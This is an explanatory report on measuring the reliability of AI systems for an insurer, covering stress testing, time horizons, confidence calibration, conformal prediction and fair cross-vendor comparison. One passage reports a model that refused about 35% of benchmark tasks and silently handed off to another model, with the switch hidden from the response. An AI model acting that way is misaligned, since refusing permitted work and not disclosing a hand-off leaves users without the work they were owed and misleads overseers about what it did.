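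Adaptive stress testing pursues the second aim. In a simulated street, for example, an algorithm chooses small disturbances at each moment, such as a change in a pedestrian's speed or an error in a sensor reading. The car's software reacts, and the algorithm then chooses the next disturbances. It receives a reward if the car hits the pedestrian, a smaller one for a near miss, and a penalty for every improbable disturbance. Over many simulated runs, it learns which disturbances lead to collisions. In effect, it tries to find the sequence of disturbances x₁, x₂, … xₙ that ends in a failure and has the largest value of

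log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(xₙ)

where p is the probability of each disturbance, given what came before. Four independent disturbances that each have a 1 in 10 chance give a sequence with a probability of 1 in 10,000. A freak event with a chance of 1 in a million might also cause a collision, but the engineers would rather know about the first sequence.

The insurer can use a much simpler search. The evaluator takes a form that the system reads correctly and blurs it in 32 steps. If the system always succeeds up to some step and always fails beyond it, the evaluator can find the boundary in five tests by repeatedly trying the middle of the remaining range. Real systems fail erratically near the boundary, so the evaluator needs to test several forms at each step. Counting wrong characters also guides the search better than marking the whole form right or wrong, because the count rises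 before the form becomes unusable.

If a simulator is unrealistic, the failures that a search finds in it may not occur in real use. Artificial blur may not resemble the blur in a photograph that a customer took in a moving car, and engineers learn nothing about real roads from a collision that depends on a quirk of simulated physics. A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence of safety, because it may not have tested the conditions under which the system fails.

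A search favours difficult cases, so the share of failures it finds is not the system's error rate. Importance sampling, one of the techniques in the survey, corrects for this by giving less weight to cases that the search chose more often than they occur in real use. It works only if the evaluator knows how likely the search was to choose each case, which is often impossible to know when an algorithm searches only for the worst result.

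### Confirming a suspected region on new data

Slice discovery and adaptive search both examine many groups of cases and report the worst, so some of the regions they find are accidents.

Suppose a system misreads 5% of documents at random, and an algorithm sorts 2,000 of them into 100 groups of 20. Each group contains one misreading on average. The chance that a particular group contains four or more is only 1.6%, but with 100 groups there is an 80% chance that at least one does. The evaluator would then report a region with an error rate of at least 20%, four times the average, although the system has no weak region. An algorithm that uses the errors to form the groups will produce such false regions even more easily. People can also readily find explanations for them, since any 20 documents will have something in common.

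The evaluator can check the finding by writing down a description of the region and collecting 100 new documents that fit it. The system will misread about 5 of them if the finding was due to chance, and about 20 if the region's error rate really is 20%. If the evaluator confirms the region only when the system misreads 11 or more, they will confirm a chance finding about 1% of the time and miss a real region less than 1% of the time. With ten suspected regions to check, raising the threshold to 12 keeps the chance of confirming any chance finding below 5%.

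A clerk should choose the new documents from the written description, without using the algorithm that found the group. This tests whether the description is right as well as whether the errors were a coincidence. If the system reads the new blue-ink letters well, blue ink didn't cause the original failures, though they may still have had some other cause in common.

### Predicting success from difficulty

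Item response theory places systems and tasks on a common scale. Psychologists developed it for exams, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives the probability that a system with ability θ succeeds on a task with difficulty b as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. It rises to 88% when ability is two units higher and falls to 27% when ability is one unit lower. The evaluator supplies a table of which systems succeeded on which tasks, and a computer finds the abilities and difficulties that fit it best. (The mixed models of the previous section have almost the same form.)

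*CWE-bench* (2026) gave eleven AI agents four attempts at each of 250 computer security tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra formed the top tier, with abilities too close to separate. A statistical model predicted that this tier would have a 77% chance of success on a task of median difficulty, compared with 61% for the middle tier and 42% for the lowest. It also estimated that 66 tasks (95% interval 48 to 78) were beyond the ability of the strongest agent, meaning that this agent would probably fail them more often than not.

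This boundary marks a 50% chance of success, far below what the insurer needs. Under the formula, an agent has a 99.9% chance of success when its ability exceeds the task's difficulty by 6.9 units. An agent with a 77% chance on the median task is only 1.2 units above that task's difficulty, so the formula predicts a 99.9% chance only on tasks at least 5.7 units easier than the median. Four attempts per task are too few to test that prediction.

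The Rasch model also assumes that the same tasks are hard for all systems. The insurer's two products break this assumption because handwriting is much harder than type for the pipeline but no harder for the single model, so no single difficulty value can describe both. When an evaluator compares unlike designs, this kind of poor fit is worth reporting because it shows where the products differ.

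A task also gets a difficulty value only after systems have attempted it, so the insurer can't use these values to judge how hard tomorrow's letters will be. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, addressed this by estimating difficulty from a task's features. They used four sets of programming tasks and took features from the problem statement, the existing code, the tests and a reference solution. They predicted agents' success on unfamiliar tasks better than a baseline that assumed each agent would succeed at its average rate.

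Ge and colleagues also treated an agent's ability as the sum of one part for its language model and one for its scaffold. This let them predict results for new combinations of familiar models and scaffolds. But they had to leave out agents whose developers didn't disclose the model, which would exclude many products that an outside evaluator might want to test. Features from a reference solution are useful mainly to people who write tests, because users don't usually have the correct answer in advance. An insurer that uses software to read letters, for example, doesn't already have a record of their contents.

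### Predicting success from what a task demands

A single difficulty value doesn't explain why a task is hard. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 18 scales, each for a different demand. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, attention, and understanding other people's beliefs. Five cover branches of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the task is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale runs from 0, where the task makes no such demand, to 5 and above, with written descriptions and examples for every level.

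The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample of the questions and then agreed on consensus ratings. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus. The researchers then ran 15 language models on all the questions.

To measure one ability, they plot a model's success rate against the level of the matching demand, using only questions on which no other demand is higher. They fit a falling curve to the results and define the ability as the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it should usually succeed at level 3 and succeed less than half the time at level 5.

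This ability doesn't depend on the mix of questions. Llama answered 62% of the selected science questions correctly. If the evaluator repeated the hardest ones 500 times, Llama's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3. Its ability also doesn't depend on which other systems took the test, whereas adding new systems can change the estimates in item response theory. This is a considerable advantage for a buyer who compares manufacturers over several years.

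Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues trained a separate program, called an assessor, for each language model to predict whether it will succeed on a question before the model attempts it. Each assessor used the question's 18 demand levels and a nineteenth number for how hard the answer is to guess. It learned only from that model's results, so an evaluator could build one for any product without the manufacturer's help.

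They used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well each assessor separates successes from failures. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher predicted success rate than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They also measured the average gap between predicted and actual success rates.

| Questions to predict | AUROC | Average gap, in percentage points |
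|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 2 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 |

These figures are averages that give more weight to the more accurate language models. A Llama model retrained as an assessor that reads the question text matched the demand-based assessor on familiar tasks, at 0.84, but fell to 0.79 on new ones. Training it took about 300 hours on a graphics processor for each language model, compared with four seconds for the demand-based assessor once the questions had ratings.

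The predictions are useful for deciding which tasks to give a system, but they can't establish that it is reliable enough. Even on familiar tasks, the average gap of one percentage point is ten times the insurer's limit of 1 misreading in 1,000. The insurer could use an assessor to select the documents with the highest predicted chance of success and send the rest to clerks. The selected documents would form a region like any other, and the evaluator would have to test the system on 2,995 new ones and find no failures to support the claim that it meets the limit.

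On new benchmarks, AUROC fell most for models that reason at length before answering, by 0.05 to 0.11. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute the weaker predictions mainly to gaps in the questions, including a shortage of very hard ones. OpenAI's o1, the best model they tested, already answered 84% correctly, and models have improved greatly since. The scales also cover only text, so someone would have to write new ones for the insurer, covering features such as legibility and layout, and then check that they predict misreadings.

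### Task length as a boundary

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, summarises a model's limits on one dimension, the length of the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines length as the time a human expert needs. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as

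log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The value of α rises with the agent's ability, and β sets how quickly success declines with length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours therefore doesn't work for two hours. It has an even chance on tasks that take a person two hours, and usually finishes the ones it can do several times faster.

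The horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. The table shows this for an invented agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a β of 0.6.

| Required chance of success | Longest task according to the curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours |
| 99% | 3 minutes |
| 99.9% | 12 seconds |

METR publishes only the first two points. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. The 80% point is not measured separately. METR (2026) acknowledges that the curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom independently, so an agent that improves on the longest tasks can get a lower 80% horizon. The extra successes flatten the curve, which lowers its upper end.

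Time horizons on software tasks have grown exponentially. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the growth from 2019 through 2025 at a little less than two doublings a year. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The update added tasks that take people far longer than earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

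The trend is more certain than the horizon estimated for any one system. METR had warned before the update that its older tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Cotra reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

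The human times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of its 228 earlier tasks and used an expert's figure instead. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for such uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

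The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of that time, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

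A system's results can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A buyer who knew only a new task's length could not tell which group it belonged to. The tasks GPT-5 always failed may, like the pencilled letters, share a feature that matters more than length.

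The relationship with length does appear in *InteractiveWorld* (2026), which used 120 tasks to compare eight models that work with images as well as text. It measured length by the number of steps in a reference solution rather than in the model's own attempt, because a failing model may repeat steps until it runs out of time. The success rate was 43 percentage points lower on the longest tasks than on the shortest, with a 95% interval of 29 to 58. The study does not conclude that length causes the failures, since longer tasks may also be harder in other ways.

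Sometimes a longer task only gives a system more chances to make a mistake, as with a long file in which no page is harder than any other. METR tries to exclude such tasks. It counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because different people could work on them separately.

A horizon measured on software tasks is weak evidence about other work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, and notes that its own tasks are unusually well specified. The November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six current models on real tasks from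 the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Whether easy tasks are a safe region

Language models can make mistakes even on tasks that people find easy, so an evaluator cannot safely leave those tasks out of the search. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested several families of models in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, published in Nature in 2024. Tasks that people found easy were generally easier for the models too. But making the models larger and training them to follow instructions had not produced a range of easy tasks on which the models made no mistakes, or on which people could be relied on to notice the mistakes. In a later collection of examples, the researchers described similar problems in o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other models from that year.

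Those models are now obsolete, and current ones are far better at easy tasks. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra never solved about 2% of the prompts in Humanity's First Exam. The exam kept only prompts that earlier models had failed, so measuring how often current models fail on easy tasks in general would take a large random sample of such tasks.

The answer matters for every prediction based on a logistic curve, including the Rasch model and METR's time horizon. These curves approach 100% as tasks get easier, so they imply that some tasks are easy enough for 99.9% reliability. But if a system occasionally fails for reasons unrelated to difficulty, its real success rate might level off at 99.5%. Then no task would be short or easy enough for 99.9% reliability, and the 12-second horizon in the table would not be real. A few hundred tests, most of them on harder tasks, would probably not show whether the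 success rate levels off.

The insurer should therefore test its clear printed documents as thoroughly as its other documents. They make up 70% of its work, so an unnoticed error rate of 3 in 1,000 would cause 21 misreadings a month, about twice as many as clear handwriting causes in the earlier example. They are also the quickest to test, because 2,995 of them arrive in less than two weeks.

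## Using a system's own confidence to mark its limits

An evaluator can define a region only by features visible before the system reads the document, such as pencil or low resolution, but some misreadings share no such feature. Many systems can also return a confidence score with each answer, so the insurer can accept the readings above a chosen threshold and send the rest to clerks. Researchers call withholding the low-confidence answers abstention.

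Suppose a system misreads 300 of 10,000 documents, and 255 of those mistakes are among the 1,000 documents with the lowest confidence scores. If clerks take over these 1,000, the system makes 45 mistakes in the other 9,000, or 5 in 1,000 instead of 30. Its error rate falls even though it reads no better than before. This works only if the mistakes tend to have low scores, which the evaluator has to test.

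### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. A calibrated system is right on about 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. Discrimination is how well the confidence separates successes from failures, which AUROC measures on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Brier score depends on both. It is the average of

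(p − y)²

where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better.

The three invented systems below each read 900 of 1,000 documents correctly.

| System | Confidence | Calibrated? | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 90% on every document | Yes | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| D | 99% on 800 documents (792 right), 54% on 200 (108 right) | Yes | 0.90 | 0.058 |
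| E | 70% on the same 800, 30% on the same 200 | No | 0.90 | 0.136 |

System C is perfectly calibrated and useless for this purpose, because the insurer can only accept all its readings or none. System E's percentages are far too low, but an insurer that accepts its 800 higher-scored readings gets only 8 mistakes. The Brier score nevertheless ranks C above E. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, use a standard decomposition that explains why:

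Brier score = calibration error − resolution + a(1 − a)

Here a is the system's overall accuracy, and resolution measures how far accuracy at each confidence level differs from a. For System E, this gives 0.0788 − 0.0324 + 0.09 = 0.1364. System C's calibration error and resolution are both zero.

An evaluator with some labelled documents can recalibrate System E by replacing its 70% scores with 99% and its 30% scores with 54%, which turns it into System D. Replacing scores can't help System C, because it gives every document the same score. A buyer who can recalibrate the scores should therefore care more about discrimination than calibration.

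Alves and Vermeersch compared several sources of confidence for a small open model with 2 billion parameters. It answered about 10,700 questions, nearly all about a given text, and got 81% right. The table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and the share of answers a user could accept while keeping 95% of the accepted ones correct.

| Source of confidence | Average gap | AUROC | Share accepted at 95% accuracy |
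|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.22 | 0.88 | 62.1% |
| Classifier trained on the question and answer text | 0.30 | 0.80 | 22.7% |
| Average probability of the pieces of text in the answer | 0.11 | 0.80 | 15.4% |
| Model grades its answer in a separate step | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.5% |
| Model states a score with its answer | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0% |

The two sources with the smallest gaps were almost useless for deciding which answers to accept. Most of their scores were close to the model's average accuracy, much like System C's. Larger models may rate their own answers more accurately, so the ranking of methods may not hold for current products.

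### The error rate and the share of cases answered

Selective prediction means using a system's confidence to choose which cases it answers. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) describes the usual way to evaluate it. The evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident and calculates the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. The share of cases answered is the coverage, and the error rate among those answers is the selective risk. Plotting selective risk against coverage gives a risk-coverage curve.

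Suppose the insurer's two products each misread 30 in 1,000 documents when they answer everything.

| Share of documents accepted | Single model, errors per 1,000 accepted | Pipeline, errors per 1,000 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 1 |
| 80% | 5 | 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 5 |
| 100% | 30 | 30 |

The pipeline makes half as many errors as the single model when both accept 60% of documents, and also when both accept 90%. The single model would still look better if its manufacturer advertised 2 errors in 1,000 from accepting 60% and the pipeline's manufacturer advertised 5 in 1,000 from accepting 90%. The insurer can also compare the share of documents each system can handle at the same error rate. At 5 errors in 1,000, the single model can handle 80% and the pipeline 90%.

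Curves can cross, so the evaluator should compare products at the share or error rate that the buyer will use. A summary such as AUROC averages over the whole curve and can hide a sharp drop at one end. In Alves and Vermeersch's experiment, a model built to make yes-or-no decisions could accept 57.3% of answers at 90% accuracy but only 0.2% at 95%, because some wrong answers had very high scores.

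When a system's confidence only moderately separates its correct answers from its wrong ones, meeting a strict error target means discarding many correct answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce the error rate to 5%, a user would have to discard 52% of the model's correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the user would still lose about 28% of them, and the loss would fall below 5% only at an AUROC of about 0.95. According to their review, published AUROCs for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

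The evaluator should choose the threshold on one set of documents and measure the error rate on another. When Alves and Vermeersch chose a threshold that gave one text-based classifier 97% accuracy, the classifier reached only 94.2% on answers they had held back. The rule of three applies only to the accepted documents. If the product accepts 80% of documents, the evaluator needs about 3,744 to obtain 2,995 accepted ones, and the product must get all 2,995 right to support an error limit of 1 in 1,000.

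### Ranking repeated answers

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) proposes a method for systems that return no confidence score. It requires no access to the system beyond asking it the same question several times. The method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses labelled cases to set how many candidate answers to list so that the list contains an acceptable one at a chosen rate.

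The evaluator has the system answer each question ten times, merges answers that mean the same thing, such as "42" and "42.0", and ranks them by frequency. For each question in a labelled calibration set, the evaluator records the rank of the first acceptable answer. If there are n calibration questions and the permitted miss rate is α, the evaluator sorts these ranks from lowest to highest and finds the one in position

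k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

For a new question, the list then contains that many of the most frequent answers.

Suppose there are 99 calibration questions. The acceptable answer ranks first on 90 of them, second on 6 and third on 3.

| Required rate | Position | Rank there | List for a new question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90th | 1 | The most frequent answer |
| 95% | 95th | 2 | The two most frequent answers |
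| 99% | 99th | 3 | The three most frequent answers |

If a new question comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined order. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of having a rank no higher than 2, the rank of the question now in 95th position. This reasoning doesn't depend on how the system works or how often it is wrong, though a worse system needs longer lists.

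Mouzouni also defines a *reliability level*, the number of calibration questions on which the most frequent answer is acceptable, divided by n + 1. Here it is 90/100, or 90%, which is almost the same as the accuracy of a majority vote. It is an estimate rather than a guaranteed minimum, and the 95% lower bound from 90 successes in 99 questions is about 85%.

Sometimes none of the ten answers is acceptable. The method therefore adds "none of these" after the last candidate and scores such questions by its rank. If ten readings of a date produce 4 March seven times and 3 April three times, "none of these" ranks third. If all ten agree, it ranks second, so every list with two places includes it. In the example above, a 95% target would add "none of these" to the list for every document on which all ten readings agreed, including the documents the system read correctly. A clerk might find such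 lists useful, but an insurer that needs one date per form can't automate much with them.

### Results across models

Mouzouni tested three OpenAI models and two open-weight models, all older than today's leading systems. The table gives each model's reliability level on two tests run on all five, with the 95% lower bound in brackets.

| Model | Academic multiple choice (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
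|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83.4% (80.6%) | 94.6% (92.9%) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 81.6% (78.7%) | 96.0% (94.5%) |
| Mistral Small | 77.8% (74.7%) | 93.8% (91.9%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.7% (63.2%) | 95.4% (93.8%) |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 66.5% (63.0%) | 89.8% (87.5%) |

Llama 4 Maverick beats Mistral Small in mathematics but loses by 11 points on the academic questions, so even this single number has to be measured separately for each kind of task. The highest level in the study is GPT-4.1's 96.8% on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. It is also the least trustworthy, because GPT-4.1 judged its own answers without reference answers.

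With a 90% target, GPT-4.1's lists contained an acceptable answer or the warning on 96% to 98% of questions in each of five tests. But on programming tasks, only 71% of the lists contained an acceptable answer, and 72% carried the warning. On MMLU, the figures were 84% and 89%. Mouzouni acknowledges that the warning is blunt and gives little information about individual questions once the list has two places.

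Taking the most frequent of twenty answers instead of a single answer reduced GPT-4.1's error rate on MMLU only slightly, from 21.2% to 20.0%. If a system's most likely answer is wrong, asking again makes the mistake look more certain. The most likely answer was wrong in almost all of GPT-6.2 Astra's failures on Humanity's First Exam, so checking whether repeated answers agree may become less useful for detecting errors as models become more consistent.

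### What the guarantee covers

The conformal guarantee holds only on average over questions like those in the calibration set. Low-resolution handwriting makes up 5% of the insurer's documents, so a 95% guarantee could hold even if the lists missed the correct contents of every such document.

Confidence scores can also be less informative in the regions where the insurer needs them most. Grimbly tested seven open models on the same multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. The models' AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. To keep their error rate as low as in English, they could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions. Scores that perfectly separated correct answers from incorrect ones would have raised that share to about 51%. Recalibrating the scores for each language left it at 7.6%, because recalibration doesn't change how the answers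 rank by confidence. Part of the AUROC gap may be because the questions were harder for the models in the African languages, but either way the scores are less useful for deciding which answers to trust.

The evaluator can calibrate each region separately, but a 99.9% guarantee then requires at least 999 labelled documents per region, since with fewer the position k lies beyond the end of the list. This is fewer than the 2,995 clean documents the classical test requires, but it supports a weaker claim. The 99.9% is an average over all the calibration sets the evaluator might have drawn, and some of those sets make the system look more reliable than it is. For example, a system that misreads 3 in 1,000 documents still has a 5% chance of reading all 999 correctly.

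The guarantee also depends on new questions coming from the same source as the calibration questions, so it may no longer hold after a software update or a change in the insurer's mail. Thresholds on ordinary confidence scores have the same weakness. When Alves and Vermeersch applied their best classifier to six unfamiliar sets of questions without changing its threshold, the accuracy of the answers it accepted fell from 95% to 88%.

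### Whether agents know when they have failed

In a study of 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench (customer service tasks) but not on GAIA (general assistant tasks), where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. An agent may therefore estimate its overall success rate well without being able to tell which of its answers are wrong.

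Their combined score for predictability, 1 minus the Brier score, can hide an agent's inability to tell its failures from its successes. An agent that is right on 75% of tasks and always reports 75% confidence scores 0.81. An agent that is right on 95% and always reports 95% scores 0.95, although its confidence is no better at distinguishing failures from successes. Part of the improvement in the confidence component of their reliability score may therefore come from higher accuracy alone. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, a summary of the same project, recommends measuring calibration and discrimination separately.

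*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for an answer and a probability on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best (lowest) Brier score, 0.103, with accuracies of 76.0% and 82.7%. If each model had reported its own overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, Claude would have scored 0.182 and Gemini 0.143. Varying confidence from question to question therefore improved Claude's score about twice as much as Gemini's. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and reporting 25%. A quarter of the questions couldn't be answered without having seen a particular object or event, so these scores don't predict how the models' confidence would perform on ordinary work.

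### Confidence in words, and confidence that is missing

Any manufacturer's language model can easily be asked to state its confidence in words, but stated confidence is often a weaker signal than confidence based on the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60 for stated confidence in four models, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for probability-based confidence. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also found that stated confidence was the weaker signal on every dataset it tested.

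The result also depends on when the evaluator asks for a confidence score. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores in mathematics distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance when it gave them before solving the problem (an AUROC of 0.50), but reached 0.79 when it gave them afterwards. An evaluator comparing products therefore has to use the same wording and timing for all of them, and report both.

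Manufacturers don't always make answer probabilities available, and few outsiders can read a model's internal state. An evaluator can still train a classifier on the system's questions and answers, as Alves and Vermeersch did, or measure agreement between repeated answers. Neither option suits every design. The insurer's pipeline, for example, might return the same reading ten times whether it was right or wrong, so agreement would not measure its confidence. Having another language model check the answers is not a safe substitute, because in Mouzouni's tests a single check by GPT-4.1 approved between 38% and 94% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the task.

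To compare products without prescribing their design, the evaluator can let each manufacturer supply a confidence score by any method, then draw each product's risk-coverage curve from the results. A product that supplies no score is plotted as a single point, at 100% of documents. This rule does not disadvantage the insurer, which could not have used such a product to sort its documents anyway.

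### Scores tuned for the test

A manufacturer can improve some confidence measures without making the product more useful. If the test measures only calibration, the manufacturer can imitate System C by reporting the average accuracy on every document. The Brier score is harder to exploit because reporting the true probability of being right gives the best expected score. If a system has an 80% chance of being right, its expected Brier score is 0.16 if it reports 80% and 0.20 if it reports certainty. But a manufacturer that knows the test questions can still make its product report low confidence on the ones it gets wrong.

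Training can also change the confidence a model reports more than the judgement behind it. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) notes that methods which train stated confidence act on how the model reports it, and that a model can state different confidence for answers with the same meaning. An evaluator can check for this inconsistency by rewording some questions and comparing the confidence scores.

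A manufacturer could also tune the threshold, setting it high for the evaluation so that the product declines every doubtful document, and lowering it for customers who want to pay fewer clerks. The insurer should therefore treat the threshold as part of the system under test, fix it before the evaluation, and check after purchase that the product declines about as many documents as it did in the test.

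## Comparing systems from different manufacturers fairly

If the insurer compares two products that were tested with different documents, settings, graders or time limits, any of these differences could explain why one scored higher. A fair comparison keeps these conditions equal where that makes sense and reports any remaining differences.

### Models, scaffolds and products

The evaluator first has to decide what to compare. They can compare bare models, with as little surrounding software as possible, or put each model in a common scaffold, with the same tools, memory and instructions. They can also compare complete products as the manufacturers sell them.

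The insurer should compare products, because that is what it will use. A company that wants to build its own document reader should instead test each model in the scaffold it plans to use. Shared scaffolds also exclude some designs. The insurer's pipeline, for example, has no single model that an evaluator could move into other software, so the evaluator can compare it only as a product.

It can even be unclear what counts as part of the product being tested. The article *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks with checkable outcomes. On about 35% of the tasks, the model refused and switched partway through to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. The switch appeared in a separate log but not in the response. The evaluators therefore compared Fable 5 with other models both on tasks it completed alone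 and on tasks Opus 4.8 contributed to.

A buyer needs a score that covers all the tasks, since customers also receive the answers that Fable 5 didn't produce alone. The tasks it completed alone are better evidence about the model itself, but they exclude any that its safeguards flagged, so the evaluator has to score competing models on the same subset.

### Common conditions or best conditions

Testing models under identical conditions is not always fair, because a prompt that suits one model may work badly for another. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, addresses this by separating grading from the production of answers. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, includes nine countries and the European Union.

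A fair comparison must always use the same grading criteria and graders for every model. How strictly the evaluator standardises prompts and settings depends on the goal. To find out which model works better with a particular prompt, the evaluator should keep the prompt and settings the same. To learn what each model is capable of, the evaluator should adjust them to get that model's best performance.

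The insurer, by contrast, wants to know how each product will perform in its own post room, so it should test each product with the settings it will use and pay for. These settings may differ between products, and they may produce worse results than the manufacturer's engineers could get. The network wrote its guidance for automated tests of models, but it also advises evaluators to reflect the conditions of use as far as practical.

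### Two setups for ARC-AGI-3

The choice of test conditions can decide which manufacturer's system scores higher. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the test, describes two setups. The standard one gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other, called a provider adapter, uses features that a manufacturer designed for its own models. For OpenAI's models, it preserves their hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

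GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% with the adapter, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Claude therefore leads by almost 9 points when both systems use the standard setup. Comparing Astra's 100% with Claude's 79% would put OpenAI 21 points ahead, but part of that gap comes from the different setups.

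ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It omits the setups, but its 99.95% for the earlier GPT-6 matches that model's adapter score, so these are probably each model's best results. If so, OpenAI's model leads Google's by about 1 point and Anthropic's by about 2, with each in its best setup.

The list can also mislead readers about progress. It shows GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, but the July score came from the standard setup, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

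OpenAI argued for the adapted conditions in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The benchmark's standard setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on the two settings it uses in its own products, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI recommends that people comparing models use these settings because they match real use.

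ARC Prize replied that it leaves provider-specific settings out of its official scores to make comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The remaining dispute was whether ARC Prize had used an older style of interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. Using the same setup for every model does not by itself make a comparison neutral, because whatever the setup leaves out will matter more to some models than to others.

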